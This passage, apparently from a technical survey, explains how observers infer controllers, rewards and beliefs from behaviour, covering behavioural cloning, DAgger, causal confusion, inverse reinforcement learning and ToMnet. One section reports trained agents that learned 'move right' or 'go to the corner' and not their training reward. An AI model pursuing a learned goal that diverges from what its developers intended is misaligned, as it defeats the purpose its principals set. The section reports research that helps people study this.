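Controllers with continuous inputs, such as steering rules, raise a similar problem. The inputs must keep varying enough to determine every parameter, a condition control engineers call *persistent excitation*.

Suppose a robot follows a wall by turning at a rate

u = a·x + b·z

where *x* is its distance from the intended path and *z* is its angle to the wall. The observer wants to find *a* and *b*. In all the recordings, *z* happens to be twice *x*, and the turning rate is five times *x*. Every pair of numbers with a + 2b = 5 then fits perfectly, including (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). If someone places the robot parallel to the wall but one unit off its path, so that x = 1 and z = 0, these three controllers turn at rates of 1, 3 and 5. More recordings with the same ratio would not help, but a single exact recording with a different ratio would settle both numbers.

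For a linear rule with a list of inputs φ, the formal condition is that some window length *N* and some constant α > 0 exist such that, in every window of *N* steps,

Σ (v · φ)² ≥ α for every direction v of length 1

In the example, 2*x* − *z* is always zero, so the sum is zero in that direction and the condition fails. If *z* is only roughly twice *x*, the observer can calculate *a* and *b*, but small measurement errors produce large errors in both.

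An actor in routine operation may never supply the inputs needed to determine its controller. A cruise control on a flat road keeps the car's speed almost constant, so recordings of it contain little evidence of how it would respond to a steep descent. The better a controller does its job, the less its inputs vary. Engineers who can interfere with a system therefore add a test signal. In a linear system, a signal made of *k* sine waves of different frequencies can reveal up to 2*k* parameters.

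Many observers also see only where an actor went, not what it commanded its motors to do. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl, 2016) presents a method for this case. The method calculates a probability distribution over all the controllers that could have produced the recorded states, without assuming that the actor is optimal or has a goal. It does assume that the observer knows the dynamics, because an observer free to assume any dynamics could make any path consistent with any controller. For example, a robot that drifts left may have steered left, or the floor may slope.

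In the simplest version of the method, each state has separate action probabilities, and the observer starts by treating all actions as equally likely. For a state that the actor never visited, the prediction stays at 25% for each of four actions. Any better prediction requires an assumption that links the new state to familiar ones. The fuller version by Šošić and colleagues uses the recordings to group states that seem to share a controller.

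### How small errors grow

Behavioural cloning fits one function to all the recorded pairs of situation and action. Researchers usually test the function by measuring its errors on pairs held out from the same recordings. A function with low error on those pairs can still perform poorly when it chooses the actions itself.

Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the actor, in situations that the actor's own runs produce. For simplicity, suppose this probability is the same at every step. If the copy now acts for *T* steps, the probability that it has made a mistake by step *t* is at most tε. A mistake can take it into situations that the recordings do not contain, where nothing limits its error rate. In the worst case, it is wrong at every later step. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

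ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the copy's expected total cost exceeds the actor's by at most T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the bound allows every step to be wrong and rules out nothing in this case. More exactly, a copy that never recovers from its first mistake gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. Over ten steps it averages about half a wrong step, so a run ten times as long produces about 70 times as many mistakes. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, 100 steps would contain one on average.

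Quadratic growth also occurs in less extreme cases. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as input. The paper's formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes for the same error rate and length.

An observer that never acts can have the same problem when it predicts a path of 100 steps, because it has to feed its own predictions back into the model and errors can build up. Errors do not build up when it predicts only the actor's next action and then sees what the actor did, since each prediction starts from a real situation. A test of next-action accuracy is therefore weak evidence about long forecasts.

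### Asking the actor about the copy's mistakes

Ross and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting the actor's responses in the situations that the copy gets itself into. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", and its simplest form has four steps:

1. The observer records the actor and trains a first copy.
2. The copy acts, and the observer records the situations it reaches.
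3. The actor supplies the action that it would have chosen in each of those situations.
4. The observer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new copy and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the copies has an expected extra cost over T steps of at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the average error of the best available controller on the situations that arose during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the actor takes over afterwards. If the actor can always recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is. With u = 5, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, uTε is 5, compared with 100 for ordinary cloning.

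But if one wrong turn sends a robot down a staircase, *u* can be as large as *T* and the improvement disappears. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger by training programs to imitate a human player in a racing game and a planning program in *Super Mario Bros.*, and it outperformed earlier methods in both. The player and the planning program could both be queried about situations they would not have entered themselves. Someone who only films a robot vacuum cleaner cannot query it, but someone who can also move it can get much the same information by putting it down elsewhere and watching what it does.

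### Copying the wrong cause

A copy can also fail because it responds to the wrong part of the input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking well because the light usually stays on from one frame to the next. On the road, the light can't come on until the network brakes, so the network fails to stop for a pedestrian. A network that never sees the dashboard has to use the view of the road, and drives better.

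Held-out recordings cannot reveal this mistake, because the light and the braking go together in those too. The mistake would show if someone switched the light on or off independently of the brake, which would change the confused copy's behaviour but not the driver's.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same recordings, but gave one version the actor's previous action as an additional input. In the games, this input was a small symbol on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out recordings. In Pong, the version with the symbol had lower held-out error but scored worse when it played. Because the experimenters added the previous action themselves, these tests are good evidence that it caused the failures, though they do not show how common such clues are elsewhere.

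For a more realistic case, they cite Wang and others' results on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received the car's recent path as well as the current image.

| Measure | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
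| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network that predicted the recordings better drove worse. However, the ranges for collisions overlap widely, and Wang and others did not test what caused the difference. Causal confusion is therefore only a plausible explanation.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats each part of the input as either a cause of the actor's choices or irrelevant. With *n* parts there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and a single network learns a controller for each by training with different parts hidden. The observer then finds the situations in which these controllers disagree most and asks the actor what it would do there, much as Kim and Cho's algorithm chose starting points. De Haan and colleagues report needing orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, because the observer only has to find out which parts of the input matter. If the actor cannot answer,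 the observer can let the candidate controllers act and compare their scores, provided there is a known measure of success.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticises those experiments for using simplified environments with an artificial clue. It focuses on copies that have learned to repeat the actor's previous action, a common problem because most actors usually continue what they are doing. Any observer with access to recent history should therefore have to beat the baseline prediction that the actor will repeat its last action.

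Misleading clues can also come from the current scene. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot being taught to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of a human demonstrator's gaze to guide the copy towards the relevant parts of the image. These recordings give the observer evidence about the controller's inputs that the actions alone do not contain.

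### Long runs and continuous actions

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that, under suitable conditions, cloning need not perform worse on longer runs if the copy is trained to give high probability to the recorded actions. The argument is short when the actor is deterministic and its controller belongs to a known, finite list.

Until the copy's first mistake, it and the actor are in exactly the same situations. Any copy that would make a mistake in more than a fraction η of the actor's runs has a probability of at most (1 − η)ⁿ of matching all *n* recorded runs. Adding up this probability over a list of *K* controllers gives the following result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every controller that fits all the recordings matches the actor from start to finish in all but a fraction

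η = ln(K/δ)/n

of new runs. For a million controllers, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.7%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but it starts from the error per step. The newer argument counts whole runs and uses the fact that the copy has matched many of them completely. The new runs must still begin in the same range of situations as the recorded ones.

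The result also requires the actor's controller to be on the list. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) considers copies that cannot match the actor exactly. If such a copy is trained only on recordings, its errors may compound. Methods that let the copy act during training then regain their advantage, because it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

Continuous actions create another difficulty. A copy can exactly match a choice between left and right, but almost never a steering angle, so it is slightly wrong from the first step. The effect of these errors depends on the dynamics. If deviations grow by 10% per step, an initial error of 0.1 mm becomes about 1.4 m after 100 steps. If they shrink by 10% per step, the total deviation never exceeds 1 mm, even with a new 0.1 mm error at every step.

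Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that shrinking deviations do not make cloning safe. In their examples, deviations die away quickly both when the system runs without control and when the actor controls it. But for any smooth, deterministic copy, the error when it acts can exceed its error on the actor's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

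The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own actor. Each actor keeps its own environment stable but would destabilise the other one. The recordings are not enough to show which pair produced them. A copy that did nothing would be stable in both environments, but it would not imitate the actor. A copy that imitates well enough to match the recordings must destabilise one of the two environments, where its small errors then grow exponentially. An observer that knew the dynamics could avoid this problem, although the calculation might be slow.

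In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Copies that chose among actions in a more complex, random way did better, and copies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. Over time, though, doing nothing or acting at random produced smaller errors than any of the learned copies. The system was built to be difficult, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens with real robots.

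Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the environment itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. They prove that ordinary cloning works if the actor keeps the system stable and the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. Such recordings help for much the same reason as persistent excitation, since they show the observer how the actor corrects many different deviations.

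### What a guarantee for new inputs requires

Predictions beyond the recorded inputs can be guaranteed only if the observer assumes something about what the controller could be. If the controller is assumed to follow the wall-following rule, two exact recordings with different ratios of *x* to *z* determine *a* and *b*, and therefore the response to every other input, even one a hundred times larger than any recorded. But real wheels have a top speed. A robot that follows the rule up to that speed and then turns no faster will fit all the recordings of gentle turns, but the formula will be wrong about its sharp turns. The recordings cannot show that the assumption is correct, so the observer needs other evidence for it, such as the robot's design or an inspection of its parts.

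The recordings must also include inputs to which the remaining controllers respond differently. Kim and Cho's observer compared only five candidates, but a proof has to cover every controller in the class. Covering them all took 32 short sequences with three states and two buttons, but could take more than a million attempts for the lock.

Finally, the actor's controller must stay the same between the recordings and the prediction. If a robot learns from every run, the observer can treat the learning rule as part of the controller and what the robot has learned as part of its memory, but the class of possible controllers then becomes much larger. For forecasts of many steps, the actor and its environment must also damp small deviations, and if actions are continuous, the observer also needs widely spread recordings or knowledge of the dynamics. The damping is not needed if the observer predicts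 only the next action from the actor's actual situation.

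## When an inferred goal predicts behaviour in a changed environment

A copied controller can predict correctly in every recorded situation and still fail when the environment's dynamics change. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the short path across a yard. In winter the path ices over, and the robot, which can detect ice, takes the long way round. A copy fitted to the autumn recordings still predicts the short path. An observer that has inferred the robot's goal, such as arriving soon without falling, can work out the best route under the new dynamics and predict the detour.

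This only works if the robot notices the ice, keeps its old goal and plans about as well as the observer assumes. The observer must also have inferred the right goal, which is often impossible with recordings from a single environment.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers usually express a goal as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step the actor takes, and the actor tries to collect a large total. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, a machine uses a given reward function to learn a controller. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from behaviour.

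The observer needs an assumption about how the actor turns its reward into actions. Without one, the fact that an actor chose *a* over *b* is not evidence that it values *a* more. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common assumptions:

- The actor is optimal and always takes an action with the highest value.
- The actor is *Boltzmann-rational*. It takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the total discounted reward that it can expect after the action. A larger β means fewer mistakes.
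- The actor maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, an assumption called *maximal causal entropy*.

To predict behaviour in a changed environment, the observer finds a reward that explains the actor's behaviour under the old dynamics. It then calculates what an actor with that reward would do under the new dynamics.

### Two rewards behind one behaviour

Suppose an actor repeatedly chooses between actions *a* and *b*. Action *a* leads to outcome X or outcome Y, each with probability one half. Action *b* always gives a reward of 0.4. One possible reward function gives 1 for X and 0 for Y, and another gives 0 for X and 1 for Y. Under either function, *a* gives an average reward of 0.5, so an optimal actor always chooses *a*.

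Watching a less reliable actor would not help. A Boltzmann-rational actor with β = 10 chooses *a* with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, under both rewards, so the observer cannot learn which reward the actor has, however many choices and outcomes they record.

Now the dynamics change, and *a* leads to Y nine times in ten. The value of *b* is still 0.4.

| Reward | Value of *a* before | Value of *a* after | Chance of choosing *a* before | Chance of choosing *a* after |
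|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for X, 0 for Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 73% | 5% |
| 0 for X, 1 for Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73% | 99% |

An actor that wants X will switch to *b*, and an actor that wants Y will choose *a* even more often. A copied controller predicts a 73% chance of *a* in both cases. If the actor wants X, that prediction is badly wrong, but an observer that inferred the Y reward does worse because it predicts a 99% chance of *a*. Replanning with the wrong reward can therefore be less accurate than not replanning.

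Many other rewards fit the same recordings. If *x* is the reward for X and *y* the reward for Y, any pair with x + y = 1 gives *a* a value of 0.5. Even a tiny change in the dynamics can make some of these pairs imply different choices. With x = 6 and y = −5, raising the chance of Y from 50% to 51% lowers the value of *a* to 0.39, just below the value of *b*.

### What one environment leaves open

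*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour. Two kinds of change to the reward do not affect the behaviour of Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy actors.

One kind, *redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average the same. This is how the X reward and the Y reward differ. The other kind is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state *s* and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

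R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds reward when the actor enters a state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. This changes the total reward of every plan from a given starting state by the same amount, so the actor has no reason to change its choice.

Both kinds are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If the observer is right about how the actor plans and has enough data, any reward that fits the recordings will rank all possible controllers in the same order as the true reward. If the actor is always optimal, the observer can learn from the recordings which controllers are best, but usually not how the others compare.

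The guarantee no longer holds once the dynamics change. Using a measure of how differently two rewards rank controllers, Skalse and Abate prove that any behaviour is consistent with two rewards that differ by the maximum amount under the new dynamics. This is true however small the change is, even if it affects only one state.

A grid with a slippery floor illustrates the result. An actor that tries to go right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any move with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right yields an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the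 second reward gives −1 for going right and 1 for going left, so it favours going left.

A change in the discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose an actor can reach its destination directly or through a waypoint, and we add 9 to the reward for entering the waypoint and subtract 10 from the reward for the next step. With γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. With γ = 0.8 they leave a gain of 1, which could lead the actor to go through the waypoint. Multiplying both changes by 100 raises the gain to 100, enough to outweigh almost any other reward in the environment. The theorem on discounting applies whenever there is at least one state in which the actor's choice of action affects where it goes.

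These are worst-case results over every possible reward. Skalse and Abate note that an observer could do better if it had reason to expect a simple reward, or one that is zero almost everywhere, and if all such rewards that fit the observations made similar predictions. In the two-outcome example, this expectation would rule out x = 6 and y = −5, but it would not distinguish the X reward from the Y reward, because they are equally simple.

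### Watching the actor in several environments

The direct remedy is to watch the actor under different dynamics. In the example, choices made when Y has a 90% chance reveal a second average, 0.1x + 0.9y. Together with (x + y)/2, this determines both x and y.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition. They assume that the actors maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, with weight λ, and that the reward depends only on the state and the action. For a controller π and dynamics T, every reward that fits then has the form

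r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, and *v* can be any function that gives a number to each state. An environment with *n* states therefore leaves *n* numbers undetermined. A second environment adds *n* more unknowns, but it must give the same reward for every state and action, which supplies one equation for each pair. The equations determine the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when the matrix of their coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The constant never matters for prediction, because adding the same amount to every step does not affect any choice.

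This condition depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so an observer who knows these can check it before watching anyone. Rolland and colleagues checked it on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 every time, as the condition requires. In a grid with 100 squares, changing either the amount of random movement from 20% to 40% or the discount factor alone was enough to recover the reward.

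Some rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many environments the observer uses. If the state includes something the actor cannot influence, such as the wind, a reward for windy weather has no effect on what the actor does. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable in such cases.

An observer can predict behaviour in a new environment without knowing the full reward, provided that every reward that fits the recordings gives the same behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens exactly when watching the actor in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a windy grid with 400 states, recordings from four environments with different wind patterns were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other pattern.

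They also tested an economic model in which a firm decides how much to invest as its productivity fluctuates. The observer saw optimal firms in two environments, where random shocks to productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552, well below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the recordings still determined the firm's behaviour when the standard deviation was 0.6. If the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, it could recover the weights exactly.

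All these calculations used the actors' exact controllers, and the actors were simulated to fit the planning assumption. The calculations confirm the mathematics but give no evidence about real firms.

### Environments that are too similar

With a finite number of recordings, the observer only has estimates. In the two-outcome example, let v₁ be the value of *a* when Y has a 50% chance, and v₂ its value when Y has probability *q*. Then

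y − x = (v₂ − v₁)/(q − 0.5)

An error of 0.02 in v₂ changes the estimate of y − x by 0.05 if q = 0.9, but by 2 if q = 0.51, which is enough to change the inferred reward from the X reward to the Y reward. Rolland and colleagues' rank condition holds in both cases because it depends only on whether the environments differ.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a sequence of choices. An actor receives a reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. In the first environment, its actions don't affect which state it moves to. In the second, one action in state 0 slightly raises its chance of staying in that state. The rank condition holds, but the actor's behaviour reflects its preference so weakly that the opposite reward, which penalises state 1,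 fits almost as well. In a third environment, where the actor can stay in state 1 indefinitely, an observer who inferred the opposite reward predicts that it will leave. Measured by the actor's true reward, a controller planned for the opposite reward loses about 4.81, where the maximum possible discounted reward is 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its recordings cannot detect, and the angle describes how far apart those two sets point. If the inferred reward makes both actors optimal to within ε̂, its loss in any other environment is at most

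ε = ε̂ / [ησ·sin²(θ/2)]

where θ is the relevant angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound about four times larger.

The loss is how much worse the controller planned from the inferred reward performs than the actor's best controller. Because of the bonus for unpredictability, each environment has only one best controller, so if the loss is zero, the predicted and actual behaviour are the same.

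Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward from one environment can be used in others that are close enough to it. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that even a tiny change could be disastrous, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and accept a small loss. In the two-outcome example, suppose the observer knows that *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1. Every reward that fits then predicts that an optimal actor will keep choosing *a* until the chance of Y rises above 60%. Reversing the prediction at 51% took rewards outside that range, such as 6 and −5.

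They tested the effect of the angle in a grid where one actor faced a north wind and another an east wind. The chance that the wind pushed the actors ranged from 1% to 100%, and the observer had between 1,000 and 1,000,000 recordings of each actor. When the wind pushed more often, the two environments differed more, and the inferred reward worked better both in a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had been rearranged. The guarantee is often too weak to be useful because its constants can be very large. For the most common version of the bonus, the constants grow exponentially as the actor looks further ahead.

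### Choosing where to watch

If the observer can change the environment, it can select the dynamics that will reveal most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies active observation to this choice. Its observer chooses the dynamics of the environment in which the actor will be recorded, whereas Kim and Cho's observer chose where a robot should start.

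The observer has a fixed list of possible dynamics. It first records the actor under each one in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much each set of dynamics would add to what it already knows, records the actor under the most informative one, and updates its estimate. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial recordings, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. For dynamics outside the list, there may be an additional error that more recordings cannot remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that never affect behaviour under the listed dynamics.

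The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the actor is optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. If the actor falls short of this, the guarantee still holds, but with an added error proportional to the shortfall.

In one set of experiments, the observer had ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and made 100 recordings. Villin and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly different" lists, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount. In the "unevenly different" lists, some environments were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

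| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred reward, active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Inferred reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation designed to withstand changes in dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

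When recordings came from only one environment, an inferred reward predicted behaviour less well than a clone of the controller, so the usual argument for inferring goals failed in the setting where observers most often work. The inferred reward did far better than the clone when recordings came from several environments that differed evenly. When the environments differed unevenly, visiting each in turn gave almost no advantage over a clone (19.59 against 20.01), and most of the improvement came from choosing well which environments to visit.

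Villin and colleagues also used 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 recordings as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the actor wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. The experiments used small simulated worlds and actors that matched the planning assumption, so the method's value for watching people or physical robots is still unknown.

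### A wrong model of how the actor plans

An observer with the wrong assumption about planning can infer the wrong reward even from perfect recordings. Suppose the actor in the two-outcome example has β = 10, but the observer believes that β = 5. The actor chooses *a* 73% of the time, and the observer concludes that *a* is worth 0.6, when it is worth 0.5. The observer ranks the two actions correctly but overestimates the difference between them, which could lead it to make wrong predictions once the dynamics change.

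Skalse and Abate prove how wrong each assumption can be before the observer's inference fails, provided the environment stays the same. An observer that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will still identify the best controllers if the actor takes its best actions most often and every other action occasionally. To rank all controllers correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any departure from it can lead the observer to infer a reward with different best controllers. People depart from all three assumptions, for example by giving extra weight to immediate rewards or by avoiding risk.

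Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that an actor's goal and its way of planning cannot both be learned from the same recordings without further assumptions. Any behaviour fits many combinations of the two. An actor that chooses *a* may be a good planner that values the outcomes of *a*, a planner that has the opposite values and always picks the option it values least, or one that has no goal and simply chooses *a*. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the last two explanations can be as simple as the first.

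Some of this ambiguity does not affect prediction. A good planner that wants X and a perverse planner that wants to avoid X will both switch to *b* when Y becomes more likely, because the perverse planner's reversed goal and reversed planning cancel out. An observer needs to tell them apart to help the actor, but not to predict what it will do. The actor with no goal will keep choosing *a*. Recordings from changed environments can therefore rule it out, so they provide evidence about planning as well as rewards.

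### Actors with mistaken beliefs

A rational actor may also be wrong about the dynamics. If the actor wants X but has not noticed that *a* now usually leads to Y, it will keep choosing *a*. An observer that assumes the actor knows the new dynamics will wrongly conclude that it wants Y.

*Inverse rational control* tries to infer the actor's reward and its beliefs about the dynamics together. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for animals that move continuously and have noisy senses. The method assumes that an animal does what is best according to its own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The experimenter can see the true state of the world and the animal's actions, but not what the animal senses or believes.

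The method first trains a neural network to act well for every combination of reward and beliefs in a chosen family. The network receives the combination as an input, so one network can simulate many possible animals. Each simulated animal keeps an estimate of where things are and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every observation. The observer then searches for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable, averaging over many simulated possibilities for what the real animal sensed, since this is unknown.

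Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of a neuroscience task called "catching fireflies", using artificial actors whose rewards and beliefs they knew. They report that it recovered the correct values. The search can therefore succeed when the actor belongs to the chosen family and acts rationally given its own beliefs and rewards, but the test does not show that animals meet those conditions. The method also has to infer both rewards and beliefs, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers only rewards. In the two-outcome example, an actor that wants Y and believes Y is likely makes the same choices as one that wants X and believes X is likely. To tell them apart, the observer needs a test that affects belief and reward differently, such as showing the actor a long run of outcomes before it chooses.

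### Goals that differ from the training reward

When the actor is a trained machine, the observer may know the reward that its developers used, but treating that reward as the actor's goal can give the wrong prediction, as it did for the CoinRun agents that apparently learned "move right". Langosco and colleagues, who published that experiment in 2022, also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still tended to go to the corner.

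In training, the rewarded goal and the learned goal led to the same actions, just as the X and Y rewards do, so knowing what the developers rewarded isn't enough to tell which goal the agent learned. The later CoinRun experiment with more varied coin positions suggests that developers can sometimes remove this ambiguity during training. The experiments used small networks in simple games, so they show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is in larger systems.

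### Inferring the actor's model of the world

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the dynamics as known and infers the goal. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) considers the reverse problem, in which the goals are known because the actor accepts instructions. It proves that an observer can recover the dynamics from the actor's choices alone.

The observer estimates a probability by offering the actor a choice between two goals whose chances of success depend on it. Suppose the observer wants to know how often *a* leads to Y. It tells the actor to try *a* ten times and aim for either "Y at most *r* times" or "Y more than *r* times". A capable actor picks the more likely one. If the true probability is 0.9, the chance of more than eight Ys is 74%, so the actor picks "more than" when *r* = 8. The chance of at most nine Ys is 65%, so it picks "at most" when *r* = 9.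 The observer infers from this switch that the probability is about 0.9. More trials give a finer estimate.

The proof requires an actor that comes close to the best possible success rate on a wide range of goals that take many steps. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the actor, and its rules must not change. The actor must also be able to get from any state to any other. If the actor is competent only at single-step goals, its choices may not contain enough information to recover the environment's rules.

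An observer that meets these conditions could check directly whether an actor has noticed a change, whereas one using inverse rational control can only infer this from ordinary behaviour. The observer would need to set the actor's goals and ask it many artificial questions. An experimenter can do this with a software agent, but usually not with an animal or a stranger's robot. The dynamics recovered this way are the ones the actor's skill is adapted to, so if the path in the yard ices over after the questions end, the observer still has to find out separately about the ice and whether the robot knows about it.

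## Observers trained on many agents

Most methods in the previous section had to assume how an actor plans. An observer that has watched many other actors can learn this from them instead. In training, it watches a few runs by each member of a large population and practises predicting what that actor will do next. Machine-learning researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. When an unfamiliar actor appears, the observer starts from what the population usually does and adjusts its predictions as it sees more.

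Much of this work starts from ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*.

### ToMnet's three networks

ToMnet's actors live in grids of 11 × 11 squares, with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step an actor moves in one of four directions or stays still. The observer receives the whole grid and every action, but not the actor's reward, its controller or how far it can see. ToMnet has three parts:

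1. The character network reads the actor's past runs. It turns each run into a list of numbers and combines the lists into one, called an *embedding*, which describes this particular actor.
2. The mental-state network reads the current run so far, together with the embedding, and summarises what the actor may now know or intend.
3. The prediction network combines both summaries with the current state of the grid. It gives a probability for each next action and for each object the actor might reach, and predicts which squares the actor will visit.

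Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three networks together. For each action an actor took, the penalty was −log p, where p is the probability ToMnet had assigned to that action. After training, the networks' fixed weights encode what the population has in common, and the embedding encodes what is particular to one actor.

### How the population sets expectations

The simplest actors ignored the grid and chose among the five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each actor's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities. The distribution's parameter, α, controlled how much each actor varied its actions. With α = 0.01, almost every actor repeated a single action, while with α = 3 most actors mixed all five. Each value of α defined a "species", and each observer trained on 1,000 actors from one species.

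For these actors, the best possible prediction has a formula. If the observer has seen N actions, and n of them were action *a*, then

P(a) = (α + n)/(5α + N)

After one move to the left, the probability of another is 1.01/1.05, or 96%, for the repetitive species, but 4/16, or 25%, for the varied one. ToMnet was never given the formula, but its predictions came close to the formula's results.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested observers on species that were not in the observers' training, and the predictions got worse. The formula shows how much worse they can get. Suppose an observer trained on the repetitive species watches a varied actor move left once. It gives another left move a probability of 96% and each other action less than 1%, but the actor does something else three times in four. The observer's average penalty after that single move is about 3.5, so it predicts worse than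 an observer with no experience, which would give every action 20% and have an average penalty of 1.6.

Training on a mixture of both species reduced the problem, because the observer learned to infer which species it was watching. If both species are equally common, an actor that makes the same move five times in a row is about 100 times as likely to belong to the repetitive species as to the other. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran the cross-species test only on these random actors, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy ToMnet would lose on an unfamiliar species of more capable actors.

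### Predicting goal-seekers and trained networks

The next actors planned the best route to a favourite object. ToMnet received a single step from each of up to ten past runs, and its predictions improved with more runs. They were better than chance even with no past runs, because every actor tends to move out of corners and will take an object if it is the only one within reach.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then penalised movement heavily for a fifth of the actors, so that they usually took the nearest object. In the examples they show, one run could be enough to distinguish these actors from the others. If an actor had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. A short trip to the nearest object fits both kinds of actor, and after seeing one, ToMnet tended to predict that the actor would choose a nearby object again.

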